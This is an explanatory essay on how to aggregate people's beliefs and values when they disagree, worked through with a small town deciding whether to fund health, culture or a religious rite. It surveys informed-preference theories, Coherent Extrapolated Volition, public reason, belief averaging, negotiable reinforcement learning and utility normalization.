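| She may keep any belief the evidence doesn't refute | 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 | Rite |
| She gives claims without public evidence a credence of 0.001 | 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 | Culture |
| She knows the truth, and the clerk thinks there is a 5% chance that the rite works | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 (expected) | Rite |

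In the last row, a Dee who knew everything would put 1,000 points on the rite if it worked and none if it didn't. The clerk doesn't know whether it works, so she has to estimate what this Dee would want using her own credence, which replaces Dee's belief with hers. Even a clerk who is 98% sure that the rite is useless would expect it to get 20 points, and would fund it.

Brandt's definition of available information doesn't settle the matter, because the science of the day has no findings about the fate of souls. Dee could complete his whole procedure with her credence unchanged, and reflecting vividly on damnation might even increase her stake.

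Her belief in the rite might still weaken when she learned how she came to hold it, and that people in other religions are just as confident in rites of their own. If she ended up dividing her credence equally among 59 rival accounts, only one of which supported her rite, culture would narrowly win. But being informed doesn't require her to divide it equally, or to count the rivals in that way. Whoever adds those rules about belief to the procedure largely decides how the town spends its money.

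### Coherent extrapolated volition

Some researchers have considered informed preferences as a goal for a future AI powerful enough to reshape the world. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommend ideal preference theories as a promising approach. Actual desires would be a dangerous target, because the easiest way for a machine to satisfy as many of them as possible might be to alter people's brains so that they wanted only to lie quietly on the ground.

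The best-known proposal of this kind is an older one, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). It suggests that such a machine should first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. The machine should then act where these wishes agree. Its first job would be to find out what people would want built next, which might be a different system.

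Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. He hopes to outgrow his hatred, and if he did, the thought of the murder would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's extrapolated wishes. Fred's own wish to be a better person justifies the correction, as an anti-realist would require.

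A comment on crazy88's article describes the basic step as separating a person's values from her beliefs. The machine keeps the values, substitutes its own more accurate beliefs, and works out what she would then choose. In Dee's case, it would keep the stake of 1,000 and replace the credence of 0.9. This helps if the machine's beliefs are more accurate than hers, but it would still need a basis for its credence about souls.

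Yudkowsky also considered a version of Fred who refuses to discuss whether box A might be empty, yet would be indignant to find it empty. He calls this Fred's volition "muddled", meaning self-contradictory, and gives muddled wishes less influence. Dee might be just as stubborn about the rite, but no one will ever show her that she was wrong, as opening an empty box A would show Fred.

In this scheme, a strong and consistent wish held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so the majority doesn't always win. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. The machine should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should perhaps stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If people's wishes prove too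 unpredictable or contradictory, it should wait, ask its programmers or shut down safely rather than guess.

These rules would probably stop Dee from getting her rite unless the others came to share her wish. But because Ann prefers health and Ben prefers culture, the clerk might also find no agreement and fund nothing, even though all four residents think either programme is better than nothing. The residents might well agree on some way of choosing between the two, and the proposal is designed to look for such agreements. Yudkowsky soon worried that his rules required too much agreement, because they could make it hard for humanity to replace whatever its programmers had started with.

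The proposal has a practical advantage for people who disagree about religion. Yudkowsky imagines extremists who want their faith to rule the world but are careful enough to fear their own mistakes. They might accept a procedure that includes everybody because they expect that people would come to share their faith if they knew more. Dee could accept it for the same reason, while Ann accepted it because she expected better-informed people to give up the rite.

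Yudkowsky admitted that the procedure could produce a cruel result. If 80% of people remained selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to ignore the other 20%, or to allow the torture of newly created minds. He would not rule this out with a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. His main safeguard was a possible "Last Judge", someone who would look at the predicted outcome and could switch the machine off but not change the result.

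### Bargaining with people who want others punished

Yudkowsky gave no formula for measuring agreement. A later version of his proposal does this by adapting the imaginary parliament that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 for people unsure which moral theory is true. In the adapted version, each person has a delegate. The delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery would decide the result, so that an option with 1% of the votes would have a 1% chance of winning. This rule is meant to stop a narrow majority from doing whatever it likes to everyone else.

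Thomas Cederborg argues that this gives great power to people who want others punished. Suppose one person in 1,000 is a fanatic who thinks everyone else deserves the worst suffering a powerful machine can devise. The others value an ordinary good future at 0, a lesser punishment at −1,000 and the worst punishment at −10 million.

If there is no deal, the fanatic votes for the worst punishment, and the others must act as if it had a 1 in 1,000 chance. That chance is worth −10,000 to them, so they would rather accept the lesser punishment for certain. The fanatic may prefer this too. If the worst punishment is worth 100 to him and the lesser one is worth 1, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the worst is worth only 0.1, so he is better off with the lesser one for certain. In that case, every delegate prefers a deal to punish 999 people, although only one person wanted anyone to suffer.

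The fanatic's power comes from the cruelty of his first choice. If the worst punishment were ten times as bad, the others would accept a deal up to ten times as bad to avoid it. A fanatic willing to take extra resources instead of a punishment could demand more of them the more hateful he was. Cederborg also compares two campaigners for animals. One wants to prevent suffering, while the other wants to punish people who go on eating meat after learning the facts. Nobody could tell them apart in an ordinary debate, but the bargaining would favour the second campaigner's cause.

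Cederborg attributes the problem to the fact that a person like Steve has no real influence over which preferences about Steve the machine adopts. Under his proposed rule, a preference about Steve would count only if it expressed concern for Steve's welfare or if Steve would approve of counting it. The fanatic's wish fails both tests, so he has nothing to threaten the others with. Cederborg says this kind of influence is necessary for a safe proposal but not sufficient. He also accepts that a machine following the rule would no longer do what humanity as a group wants.

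The rule works well against open hostility, but Dee's case shows a gap. She wants to save her neighbours because she cares about them. If that counts as concern for their welfare, she keeps all her points, whether or not Ann approves. A persecutor who believed that suffering purified the soul could pass the same test. The clerk could close the gap by judging Ann's welfare according to Ann's own wishes, or by requiring her approval in every case. Dee would then lose her points for other people's souls, but the rite would still win.

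### Would the fanatics survive extrapolation?

Many defenders of extrapolation doubt that anyone would still want eternal punishment after learning the facts and reflecting. People's moral views differ partly because they have had different experiences and heard different arguments, and extrapolation would reduce those differences. The word "heretic" might not mean anything to people who knew the truth about the universe.

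This is plausible for many people, including anyone like Fred who wishes he didn't hate. But a few exceptions among billions of people are enough to cause the bargaining problem, and Cederborg argues that the fanatic's outlook is made up of ordinary moral attitudes. Many people think that wrongdoers deserve punishment, that someone with the power to punish them may have a duty to do it, and that it matters who controls the future. None of these attitudes has to rest on a factual mistake, so on Hume's view information alone could not show that they were irrational.

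Brandt argued that people who had been through cognitive psychotherapy would choose to live under utilitarian rules. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* replies that they would choose this mainly because they were already benevolent. If so, someone without that benevolence might become better informed and remain just as cruel. A procedure could be strong enough to change him, but he might find the result horrifying, and Rosati's question about authority would then apply to him too.

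Another reply is to limit how bad any outcome can be on a person's scale. If the worst punishment were worth −1,100 to the others, a 1 in 1,000 chance of it would be worth only −1.1, and they would refuse a deal worth −1,000. Cederborg doubts that such a scale would represent people's preferences properly, because a powerful machine could always devise something far worse than any punishment a human could imagine.

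Others would let the machine do only what leaves nobody worse off than if it didn't exist. Suppose it can make twenty cakes for nine heretics and a fanatic who dislikes seeing heretics eat. Giving each heretic one cake and the fanatic eleven might satisfy everyone, though it rewards him for his malice. But if even one person thinks a machine that spares heretics is worse than no machine, and would accept no compensation, there may be nothing the machine is allowed to do.

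The simplest answer is to leave the fanatics out. They are so unpopular that excluding them might cause little conflict. But the designers would be using their own moral judgement to decide whose wishes count, and one reason for extrapolating everyone was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over that decision. Excluding fanatics also wouldn't help the town much, because Dee threatens nobody and would stay in with her 900.

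## Weights that rest on beliefs nobody can check, from 1987

The clerk can't correct Dee's credence of 0.9 without relying on some other view about souls. She might refuse to let any such view, Dee's or her own, decide how the town spends its money. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued for this kind of restraint in a 1987 article, *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*. He held that a conviction can be reasonable to live by and still be an unacceptable ground for coercing other people, because coercion needs a justification from a standpoint that everyone can share.

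Nagel's test requires two things of people who want to use the state's power. They must be able to show others their reasons, so that everyone can assess the same evidence, and they must be able to explain why those who disagree are wrong, by pointing to something like missing evidence or a faulty inference. Dee could tell Ann about a revelation, but Ann couldn't examine it, and Dee's only explanation of Ann's disbelief might be that Ann hasn't had one. The test applies to the town's budget because taxes are compulsory, but it doesn't stop Dee from paying for the rite herself.

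In 1990, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz doubted that Nagel had found a second standard of justification. Someone who reasonably holds a belief already thinks it has support beyond the fact that she holds it. If Dee's faith meets ordinary standards, it is unclear why the town shouldn't be allowed to act on it, and if it doesn't meet them, Dee should doubt it too. The test also seems to exclude too much, since courts rely on a witness to a road accident even though she can't show them what she saw.

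Nagel gave up this argument in *Equality and Partiality* (1991). He still defended toleration, but now based it on principles that people could reasonably be expected to accept, knowing that they disagree about religion.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls developed a related idea called public reason. He argued that when citizens decide constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, they should appeal to values that others could reasonably accept, together with common sense and uncontroversial science. He expected reasonable people to keep disagreeing about religion because the evidence is complicated and their experiences differ, and he did not say that religious beliefs are unjustified. Outside those fundamental questions, on matters such as museum funding, he let people vote according to their wider convictions. Ben may therefore support the cultural programme because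 he thinks music improves the soul, but a compulsory payment for a rite raises the question of religious freedom.

### Public reasons and private faith

If the town may not act on Dee's belief, the rite gets no points and culture wins by 17 to 15. But the clerk can argue that Dee wants the rite very much and that the town tries to give residents what they want, without claiming that the rite saves souls. Ann can check that reason without sharing Dee's faith, and she already accepts it when the town pays for Ben's concerts.

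To exclude the 900, the clerk has to rely on Scanlon's distinction between wanting something and having a claim on others for it. His example, from 1975, was a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Even if the man cares more about the monument than about food, he has a weaker claim to help with building it than he would have to help with eating. The distinction is persuasive and applies to Dee, but it means the clerk can no longer use people's own utility functions to measure their claims. She would need a standard of urgency that the whole town could accept, and Ben's concerts might not rank high on it.

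Secular beliefs can be just as hard to check. Suppose a resident called Gail is 90% sure that insects feel pain and puts 900 points on ending the town's use of insecticide. Scientists can study how insects react to injury, but probably no available observation could show that an insect feels something. An even-handed rule would remove Gail's 900 points along with Dee's. Rawls made a similar point in 1997, when he said that neither secular philosophical doctrines nor religious ones supply public reasons.

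The same restraint applies to Ann. If nobody may rely on a view about souls, the town can't reject the rite on the ground that souls don't exist. It has to argue that Ann shouldn't pay for something whose justification she can't assess. Dee may find little comfort in the difference, because a town that ignores souls until somebody proves they exist spends its money the same way as a town whose residents are sure they don't exist.

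### When people disagree about the odds

Public justification gives the clerk a reason to leave out Dee's belief but no probability to use instead. Economists have tried to build one from everybody's beliefs, but they ran into a problem with Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 70% chance of rain on the day of the town fair, and Ben thinks there is a 40% chance. Ann is indifferent between a car if it rains and a lottery ticket with a 70% chance of a car. Ben gets nothing either way, so he is indifferent too, and by the Pareto principle the aggregate objective must also be indifferent. If the objective gives any weight to Ann getting a car, it must give rain a probability of 70%. The same argument with a car for Ben gives 40%. The objective can't give rain both probabilities, so it must give Ann, Ben or both a person weight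 of zero.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published a result of this kind in 1979, for methods that combine beliefs and values separately. In 1995, Mongin proved that if people differ in both their beliefs and their values, an objective that satisfies the Pareto principle and expected utility theory has to copy one person's preferences. No objective can meet all the conditions under the stronger form of the principle, because an objective that copies Ben's preferences ignores improvements that matter only to Ann.

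This result does not apply to the raw sum, because the raw sum violates expected utility theory. It multiplies each person's stakes by that person's own credences, so it uses no single probability for rain or for the rite's success.

### Agreeing to a duel

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives an example of what can go wrong with such a sum. Two gentlemen may fight a duel, and either can back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, since losing is fatal. Each is at least 85% sure he will win.

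If each man is exactly 85% sure that he will win, the duel has an expected utility of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 for him, so both want to fight. The raw sum is 0.2, compared with 0 for staying at home. But only one of them can win, so their actual utilities are certain to add up to 1 − 5 = −4.

Economists call this spurious unanimity, agreement that exists only because differences in belief and differences in value cancel out. In the town, Dee might want a public trial of the rite because she expects it to win converts, while Ann wants one because she expects it to put people off religion for good. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argued that agreements like these shouldn't bind society. Under the Pareto principle, they count the same as agreements between people who share their reasons.

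Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply the principle only to options whose odds everybody agrees on. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the aggregate objective must assign them equal value. The restricted principle covers lottery tickets but not the duel. Harsanyi's theorem still applies to the lottery tickets, so the objective's utility function is a weighted sum of people's utility functions. More surprisingly, its probabilities must be weighted averages of people's probabilities.

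The proof starts with an event that everyone thinks has a 50% chance of happening. Everyone is then indifferent between getting a prize if the event happens and getting the same prize if it doesn't. The objective must also rank the two equally, so it must give the event a probability of 50%.

Next, suppose Ann gives both rain and a win for the town's football team a probability of 70%, and Ben gives both 40%. The objective must also treat rain and the win as equally likely. Consider a coin toss that leads to a bet on rain if it lands heads and a bet against the team if it lands tails. Ann's chance of winning the bet is half of 70% plus half of 30%, or 50%. Ben's is half of 40% plus half of 60%, also 50%. If the objective gave rain a higher probability than a win for the team, it would put the chance of winning the bet above 50%, contradicting the first step.

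So the objective's probability for an event depends only on the list of probabilities that people give it. Mixing two events in some proportion mixes their lists in the same proportion, and the objective's probabilities must mix in that proportion too. Only a weighted sum does this, and the weights must add up to 1 because everyone gives a probability of 1 to an event that is sure to happen.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. It even allows one person to have all the weight, although further conditions can rule that out. If both gentlemen get equal weight, in beliefs and in utilities, the objective gives each a 50% chance of winning and ranks the duel below not fighting. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement is no reason for society to favour the duel, not that the duel is wrong.

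### Averaging beliefs about the rite

Dee's credence is 0.9 and her three neighbours' are zero, so the equal average is 0.225. Her stake is still 1,000, so the rite gets 225 points, 208 more than culture. If the clerk also leaves out Dee's concern for other people's souls, her stake is 100 and the rite gets 22.5 points, which is still more than culture's 17.

Averaging helps much more in a larger town, because each new sceptic adds 7 points to culture and also lowers the average credence. If all Dee's neighbours were like Ben, 11 of them would be enough to outweigh her, compared with 129 under the raw sum. If only her own soul counted, 4 neighbours would be enough.

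But averaging can also add weight to the rite. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal still give the rite no chance of working, but would each care about salvation as much as Dee does if it were real. Their stakes add nothing to the raw sum, because each stake of 1,000 is multiplied by zero. Averaging multiplies the combined stake of 4,000 by 0.225, which brings the rite back to 900 points, three-quarters of them from people who think it is useless.

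The equal weights are also hard to justify. A fair town may owe every resident equal concern, but that doesn't make all their opinions equally good evidence. If three of the four residents were like Dee, the average credence would rise to 0.675, although nobody would have learned anything about souls. The clerk could give a hydrologist more weight on a question about flooding, but the residents would disagree about who the experts on souls were. The rite loses only if Dee's weight in the average is below about 1.9%, and the clerk would need a reason to make it that small.

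*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises another objection. People may agree on the odds only because they haven't shared what they know, and the restricted Pareto condition then commits society to a mistake. For example, suppose a key is in one of four boxes. Ann knows it is in box 1 or 2, and Ben knows it is in box 1 or 3. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that it is in box 1 or 4, so the condition requires the objective to assign 50% too. If they pooled what they knew, they would be certain that it was in box 1.

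Ordinary averaging also handles new evidence badly, because the result depends on whether people average before or after they update. Suppose one engineer gives a 90% chance that a bridge is unsafe and another gives 10%. A test then comes out positive, and both agree that this result is nine times as likely for an unsafe bridge as for a safe one. If they average before the test and update the average, they get 90%. If they update separately and then average, they get about 74%.

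In 2021, Franz Dietrich derived a geometric average, which avoids this problem. For a claim that is either true or false, it multiplies people's odds together and takes a root, instead of adding their probabilities. With this method, the engineers get 90% in either order. But in the town, a single credence of zero makes the geometric average zero, so Ann alone could stop the rite. If she, Ben and Cal each had a credence of 0.001 instead, the geometric average would be about 0.0097, and the rite would get about 10 points. The ordinary average of the same beliefs would give it about 226, so the town's spending depends on which of two respectable averages it uses.

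### Brandl's rule

The restricted Pareto condition does not determine the weights on people's beliefs or utilities. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, sets them with a rule that gives every belief equal weight, rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, and adds them up. The rule leaves out anyone who is indifferent between all options.

Brandl derives the rule from six conditions. The first is that if the group ranks two options equally and a person who was completely indifferent comes to prefer one of them, the group should prefer it too, provided that her new belief gives each option the same odds as the group's did. The second is that the ranking of a set of options shouldn't depend on redundant ones, meaning options that everyone finds exactly as good as something already in the set. The other four are less controversial. The group is indifferent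 if everyone in it is, no person can impose a belief on everyone else, small changes in people's preferences don't cause sudden jumps in the group's, and it makes no difference who holds which preferences.

An example illustrates the proviso about odds. A man and a woman each value one outcome of a project at 1 and the other at 0, but they want opposite outcomes. Each is 90% sure of getting the outcome they want, so the project is worth 0.9 to each of them. A safe alternative is worth 0.9 to him and 0.8 to her, so he is indifferent and she prefers the project. Even so, Brandl's rule chooses the safe alternative, because it is worth 1.7 in total. The project is worth only 1 in total, since it satisfies just one of them however it turns out.

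In the town, Dee's scale would assign 0 to a failed rite and 1 to a successful one. The rite would get 0.225 points, health about 2.4 and culture about 2.7. The rescaling matters more here than the averaging, because even at Dee's own credence the rite would get only 0.9 points, fewer than health or culture.

Indifferent people have no preferences to add, so leaving them out makes sense when combining utilities, but it makes less sense when combining beliefs. For example, a hydrologist who is about to leave a town may not care which flood defence it builds. Brandl's rule would then ignore her opinion, even though she may know more than anyone else about which one would work.

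### Judging agreements without averaging

Some economists have avoided combining people's beliefs and asked only when an agreement deserves respect. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) accepts a change if everyone it affects prefers it and they would all still prefer it if they shared some single belief, even one that none of them holds.

Their condition rules out pure bets. Suppose two people each stake a dollar on whether the price of oil will be above $100 in a year. One thinks the chance is two-thirds and the other thinks it is one-third, so each expects to come away with about $1.33. But one person's gain is the other's loss, so no shared probability could make both expect a profit. The condition also rules out the duel, because each man needs a chance of winning above five-sixths, and no shared probability could give both men that.

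The condition does allow some deals between people who disagree about the odds. A computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of making $10 million, but she won't risk the $1 million it needs. An investor puts the chance at 30% and offers the money for half the profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. She would also welcome the deal at 30%, since he takes the risk. The earlier restriction to agreed odds doesn't cover this deal.

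However, a rule against bets doesn't protect people from false beliefs. When a man buys a useless tonic, both he and the seller would want the sale if they believed the tonic worked, so the rule allows it. For the same reason, it would allow a priest to charge Dee her life savings for the rite.

In 2014, Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed a belief-neutral standard, under which a conclusion is accepted only if it holds for every weighted average of people's actual beliefs. In one of their examples, two friends bet $100 on what a pillow is stuffed with. They can find out only by cutting it open, and replacing it costs $50. Whatever is inside, the friends will have $50 less between them, so the bet is inefficient under every belief. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler also allow beliefs outside the range that people actually hold, because if each person might be mistaken, they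 might all be.

The town can't use either standard to choose a programme. The no-betting condition only tests unanimous preferences, and the residents don't agree on a programme. The belief-neutral standard would compare the programmes at every credence from 0 to 0.9, but the best programme changes at 0.017, so no programme is best across the whole range. This may fairly reflect how little the residents' beliefs settle, but the clerk still has to decide how to spend the money.

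### Ranges of belief

Perhaps the residents seem so far apart only because the clerk made each of them give a single number. In another model, each person finds a range of probabilities plausible. She ranks one option at least as high as another only if it is at least as good at every probability in the range, and otherwise she reserves judgement.

In 2016, Eric Danan and colleagues showed that if people's values in this model are sufficiently different, the Pareto principle lets the aggregate objective give everyone positive weight only when all their ranges overlap. The aggregate's own range must lie within the overlap. Suppose Dee finds credences from 0.5 to 0.95 plausible, and her neighbours accept anything from 0 to 0.6. The overlap is 0.5 to 0.6, so the rite gets at least 500 points. If Dee accepts anything from 0 to 0.95 but her neighbours accept only 0 to 0.01, the rite gets at most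 10 points and culture wins. Residents who accept a wide range of credences therefore lose influence to those who accept only a narrow one.

Overlap isn't enough if people find some probabilities in their ranges more plausible than others. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2026) proves that the objective then has to ignore somebody unless there is a probability that everyone finds most plausible. If Dee and Ann both considered every credence from 0 to 1, but Dee found 0.50 most plausible and Ann found 0.49 most plausible, an objective that satisfied the Pareto principle would still have to ignore one of them.

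Even identical ranges can produce spurious agreement. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe two politicians considering a reform whose effects depend on which of two situations, A or B, occurs. The first politician would get 30 from the reform in A and −70 in B, and the second would get the reverse. Without the reform, each gets 0. Both think the chance of A is between 20% and 80%. At 80%, the first politician expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform, and at 20% the second expects the same.

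Neither politician is therefore willing to say that the status quo is at least as good, but they rely on opposite ends of the shared range. Their utilities always add up to −40, so an equally weighted sum favours the status quo at every probability. Kurata and Nakamura show that requiring society to withhold a judgement whenever everyone withholds it, natural as that may seem, generally forces the objective to ignore somebody's values, even if everyone has the same range of beliefs.

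They then restrict the requirement to options about which people's values agree. The result is that whenever we take one probability from each person's range, society's range must contain some weighted average of them. If one person's range is 20% to 30% and another's is 60% to 80%, society's range can't be just 80%.

*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) has a more encouraging result for people who agree on the odds but are unsure of their own values. Society can respect their shared hesitation by keeping a weighted sum for each combination of the utility functions they are considering. If Dee were unsure how much she cared about souls, the clerk could work with several possible stakes. Disagreement about whether the rite works causes the more serious conflict.

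### Rewarding people who predict well

A group could wait to see whose beliefs turn out to be accurate instead of merging everyone's beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers people who agree in advance on a plan that someone or something else will carry out. The paper is mainly about countries or individuals sharing an AI system, but the mathematics applies equally to instructions for a clerk. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan would be better for one person without being worse for another, with each person judging by her own beliefs and values.

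In its main example, Alice and Bob are going to share a cake. Each gets a utility of 20 from half of it and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Under a plan that gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan to the 20 they would get from an even split.

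Fixed person weights can't produce that plan. If the larger weight is less than twice the smaller, the weighted sum is always highest when the cake is split. If it is more than twice, the person with the larger weight gets the whole cake, whatever the colour.

Critch shows that the weights have to change with what people observe. A Pareto-optimal plan maximises a weighted sum of the expected utilities that people calculate before they see the cake. Each person's expected utility is itself a sum over the possible observations, in which she multiplies the probability she gives to an observation by the utility she expects if it occurs. Since the plan can say what to do after each observation separately, it should maximise

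a_1 × P_1(o) × E_1(o) + a_2 × P_2(o) × E_2(o)

for every observation o. Here a_i is person i's original weight, P_i(o) is the probability that she gave to o, and E_i(o) is the utility she expects after o. The new weight is therefore a_i × P_i(o). If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and see a red cake, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, and she gets all of it.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presents the same theorem for a wider range of agreements, including contracts and treaties. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent whose weights shift this way and tested it in a simple environment. If everybody starts with the same beliefs, their probabilities always match and the weights never shift, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

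The cake agreement is a bet, much like the duel. Giving one person the whole cake produces a total utility of 30, while splitting it would produce 40, and no shared belief could make both people prefer the bet. The agreement therefore fails the no-betting condition, although Critch's theorem supports it. Critch wanted plans attractive enough that people would cooperate rather than go their separate ways, but an outside judge deciding what would be best for Alice and Bob has less reason to respect a bet that one of them is bound to lose.

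Shifting weights could deal with some religious claims. In another of Critch's examples, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. If they don't appear, the plan multiplies Alice's weight by 0.1 and Bob's by 0.8, so her weight relative to his falls to an eighth of what it was. If Dee made two such prophecies, all her neighbours doubted them as Bob did, and both failed, her relative weight would fall to 1/64 of what it was. The rite would then have about 14 points and culture about 16.

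But Dee's claim is about what happens to souls, and no observation bears on it. Let c be someone's credence that the rite works. The probability that she gives to an observation o is

P(o) = c × P(o if the rite works) + (1 − c) × P(o if it doesn't)

If the outcome is unverifiable, the probability q of any observation o is the same whether or not the rite works. Then P(o) = c × q + (1 − c) × q = q for any credence c. So if Dee, with a credence of 0.9, and Ann, with a credence of zero, agree about everything else, they give each observation the same probability. The plan therefore multiplies both weights by the same number, and the ratio of their weights never changes.

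The plan also uses Dee's own beliefs to calculate her expected utility, so the rite keeps its 900 points however long the town waits. Her relative weight can still change because of predictions that have nothing to do with souls. If she gave rain an 80% chance, her neighbours gave it 40% and it rained, her relative weight would double, and the rite would count as if it had 1,800 points.

Critch acknowledges that a plan can be Pareto-optimal even if it serves one person and ignores everyone else, so people still have to bargain over the original weights. Critch also acknowledges that the theorem assumes people know one another's beliefs and no longer change their own in response. In practice, they may have an incentive to misreport what they believe. For example, someone who privately expected miracles could protect her weight by repeating her neighbours' forecasts and professing faith only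 in matters that nobody could ever check.

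## Rescaling and capping each person's weights, from 1998

The clerk has no neutral way to decide what Dee should believe about souls, but she could leave Dee's beliefs alone and limit each resident's influence. One rule scores each person's options from 0 for her worst to 1 for her best, then adds up the scores across people. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. Edi Karni published a defence of it in 1998, as did Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens in 1999. Brandl's rule is a version of it with averaged beliefs.

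Every resident values funding nothing at 0 and no programme below 0, so the clerk only has to divide each vector by its largest entry. Ben's (3, 7, 0), for example, becomes about (0.43, 1, 0). Health then has 2.43 points, culture 2.67 and the rite 1.00, so culture wins. The rite would still have got 1 point if Dee had written 900 million instead of 900.

### Why everyone gets the same range

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive the rule from conditions that are easy to state. They start from the work of the economist Kenneth Arrow, who showed in the early 1950s that no method of combining people's rankings meets a short list of reasonable-looking requirements. Their version has five conditions:

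1. The town's ranking of gambles satisfies expected utility theory.
2. The Pareto principle holds.
3. It makes no difference which resident holds which preferences.
4. Only preferences about the options on the menu count.
5. Removing an option doesn't change how the town ranks the others, provided that everyone finds it no better than her best remaining option and no worse than her worst.

Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies all five conditions, as long as there are enough possible options (twelve are enough for a town of four). Without the proviso in the last condition, no rule could satisfy all five.

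By Harsanyi's theorem, the first two conditions make the town's ranking a weighted sum, so only the person weights are missing. We can find them by putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 and imagining four extra options, each a treat for one resident. Ann's treat is as good for her as her favourite programme and as bad for each of the others as their worst option. Ben's, Cal's and Dee's treats work the same way. On the town's scale, each treat is worth its recipient's person weight. The treats differ only in who gets one, so the town must rank them equally, and the four person weights must be equal. No treat lies outside anybody's range, so the clerk can take them all off the menu without changing how the town ranks the programmes.

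None of the argument's conditions refers to how much anyone needs anything. Ann's treat and Dee's treat count equally because the clerk may not use any information that would distinguish them.

Rescaling can also change which ordinary economic policy is favoured. In one of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a firm could charge students $20 and adults $35, or it could charge everyone $30. The single price reduces the students' consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they pay, by $7,500 and raises the adults' by $18,750. Economists usually add up the dollars, which favours the single price. But on a scale where each group's surplus would be 1 if the product were free, the students fall from 0.25 to about 0.06, while the adults rise only from 0.25 to about 0.33. If there are as many students as adults, relative utilitarianism favours separate prices.

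Adding up dollars isn't neutral between people, though it may look more objective. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, points out that it favours the rich, because a dollar usually matters less to them and they can bid more for the policy they want.

### Other ways to give people an equal say

In 1970, Sen objected that the zero-to-one scale wasn't the only symmetrical one. The clerk could just as well give each person's worst option 0 and make that person's points add up to 1. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, compares this to giving each voter one vote to divide among the options.

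Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prefer to give everyone's utilities the same variance, which is the average squared distance between a person's utility for each option and her mean utility. To apply the rule, the clerk divides each vector by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

The table gives the town's results when funding nothing counts as a fourth option. The last column shows the number of people like Dee needed for the rite to win against Ann, Ben and Cal.

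| Each vector divided by | Health | Culture | Rite | People like Dee needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the raw sum) | 15 | 17 | 900 | 1 |
| Its largest entry | 2.43 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 3 |
| The sum of its entries | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Its standard deviation | 5.36 | 5.98 | 2.31 | 3 |

With only one Dee, the town chooses culture under all three kinds of rescaling. With a second Dee, the town's choice depends on which rule the clerk picked, even though each rule applies to all five residents in the same way. So in picking a rule, the clerk also decides how much influence each resident has.

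Dividing by sums favours people who care about one thing. It helps Dee because nearly all of her weight is on one goal, while her neighbours divide theirs. Cal has to split his single point between health and culture, whereas dividing by the largest entry would let him give a full point to each. The difference grows with the number of programmes. Suppose nine residents like the same ten ordinary programmes equally. If each resident has one point to spread, each programme gets only 0.9 points, and Dee's vote alone is enough for the rite to win. If the clerk divides by the largest entry, each programme gets 9 points.

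Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend equal variance using two ways of making the idea of equal say precise. Reasonable-looking conditions lead to equal variance under both approaches but to equal range under only one, so they tentatively conclude that variance is best. Equal variance can also be understood geometrically. If each person's utilities are drawn as a point in a space with one dimension for each option, the standard deviation is proportional to the distance from that point to the nearest point of complete indifference. Giving everyone the same variance therefore puts everyone equally far from indifference.

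Equalising variance can also favour a single-minded person, depending on how the clerk writes the menu. Suppose the options are a concert, a market and the rite. Five neighbours want only the concert, and Dee wants only the rite. Everyone's variance is already the same, so the concert wins by five to one. Now suppose the clerk lists 50 versions of the concert and 49 versions of the market, which differ only in dates and bunting colours that nobody cares about. Each neighbour likes half the options, so her standard deviation is 0.5, and after rescaling she prefers any concert to the rite by 2 points. Dee likes only one option in a hundred, so her standard deviation is about 0.0995, and after rescaling she prefers the rite by about 10.05 points. The five neighbours' preferences add up to only 10 points, so the rite wins.

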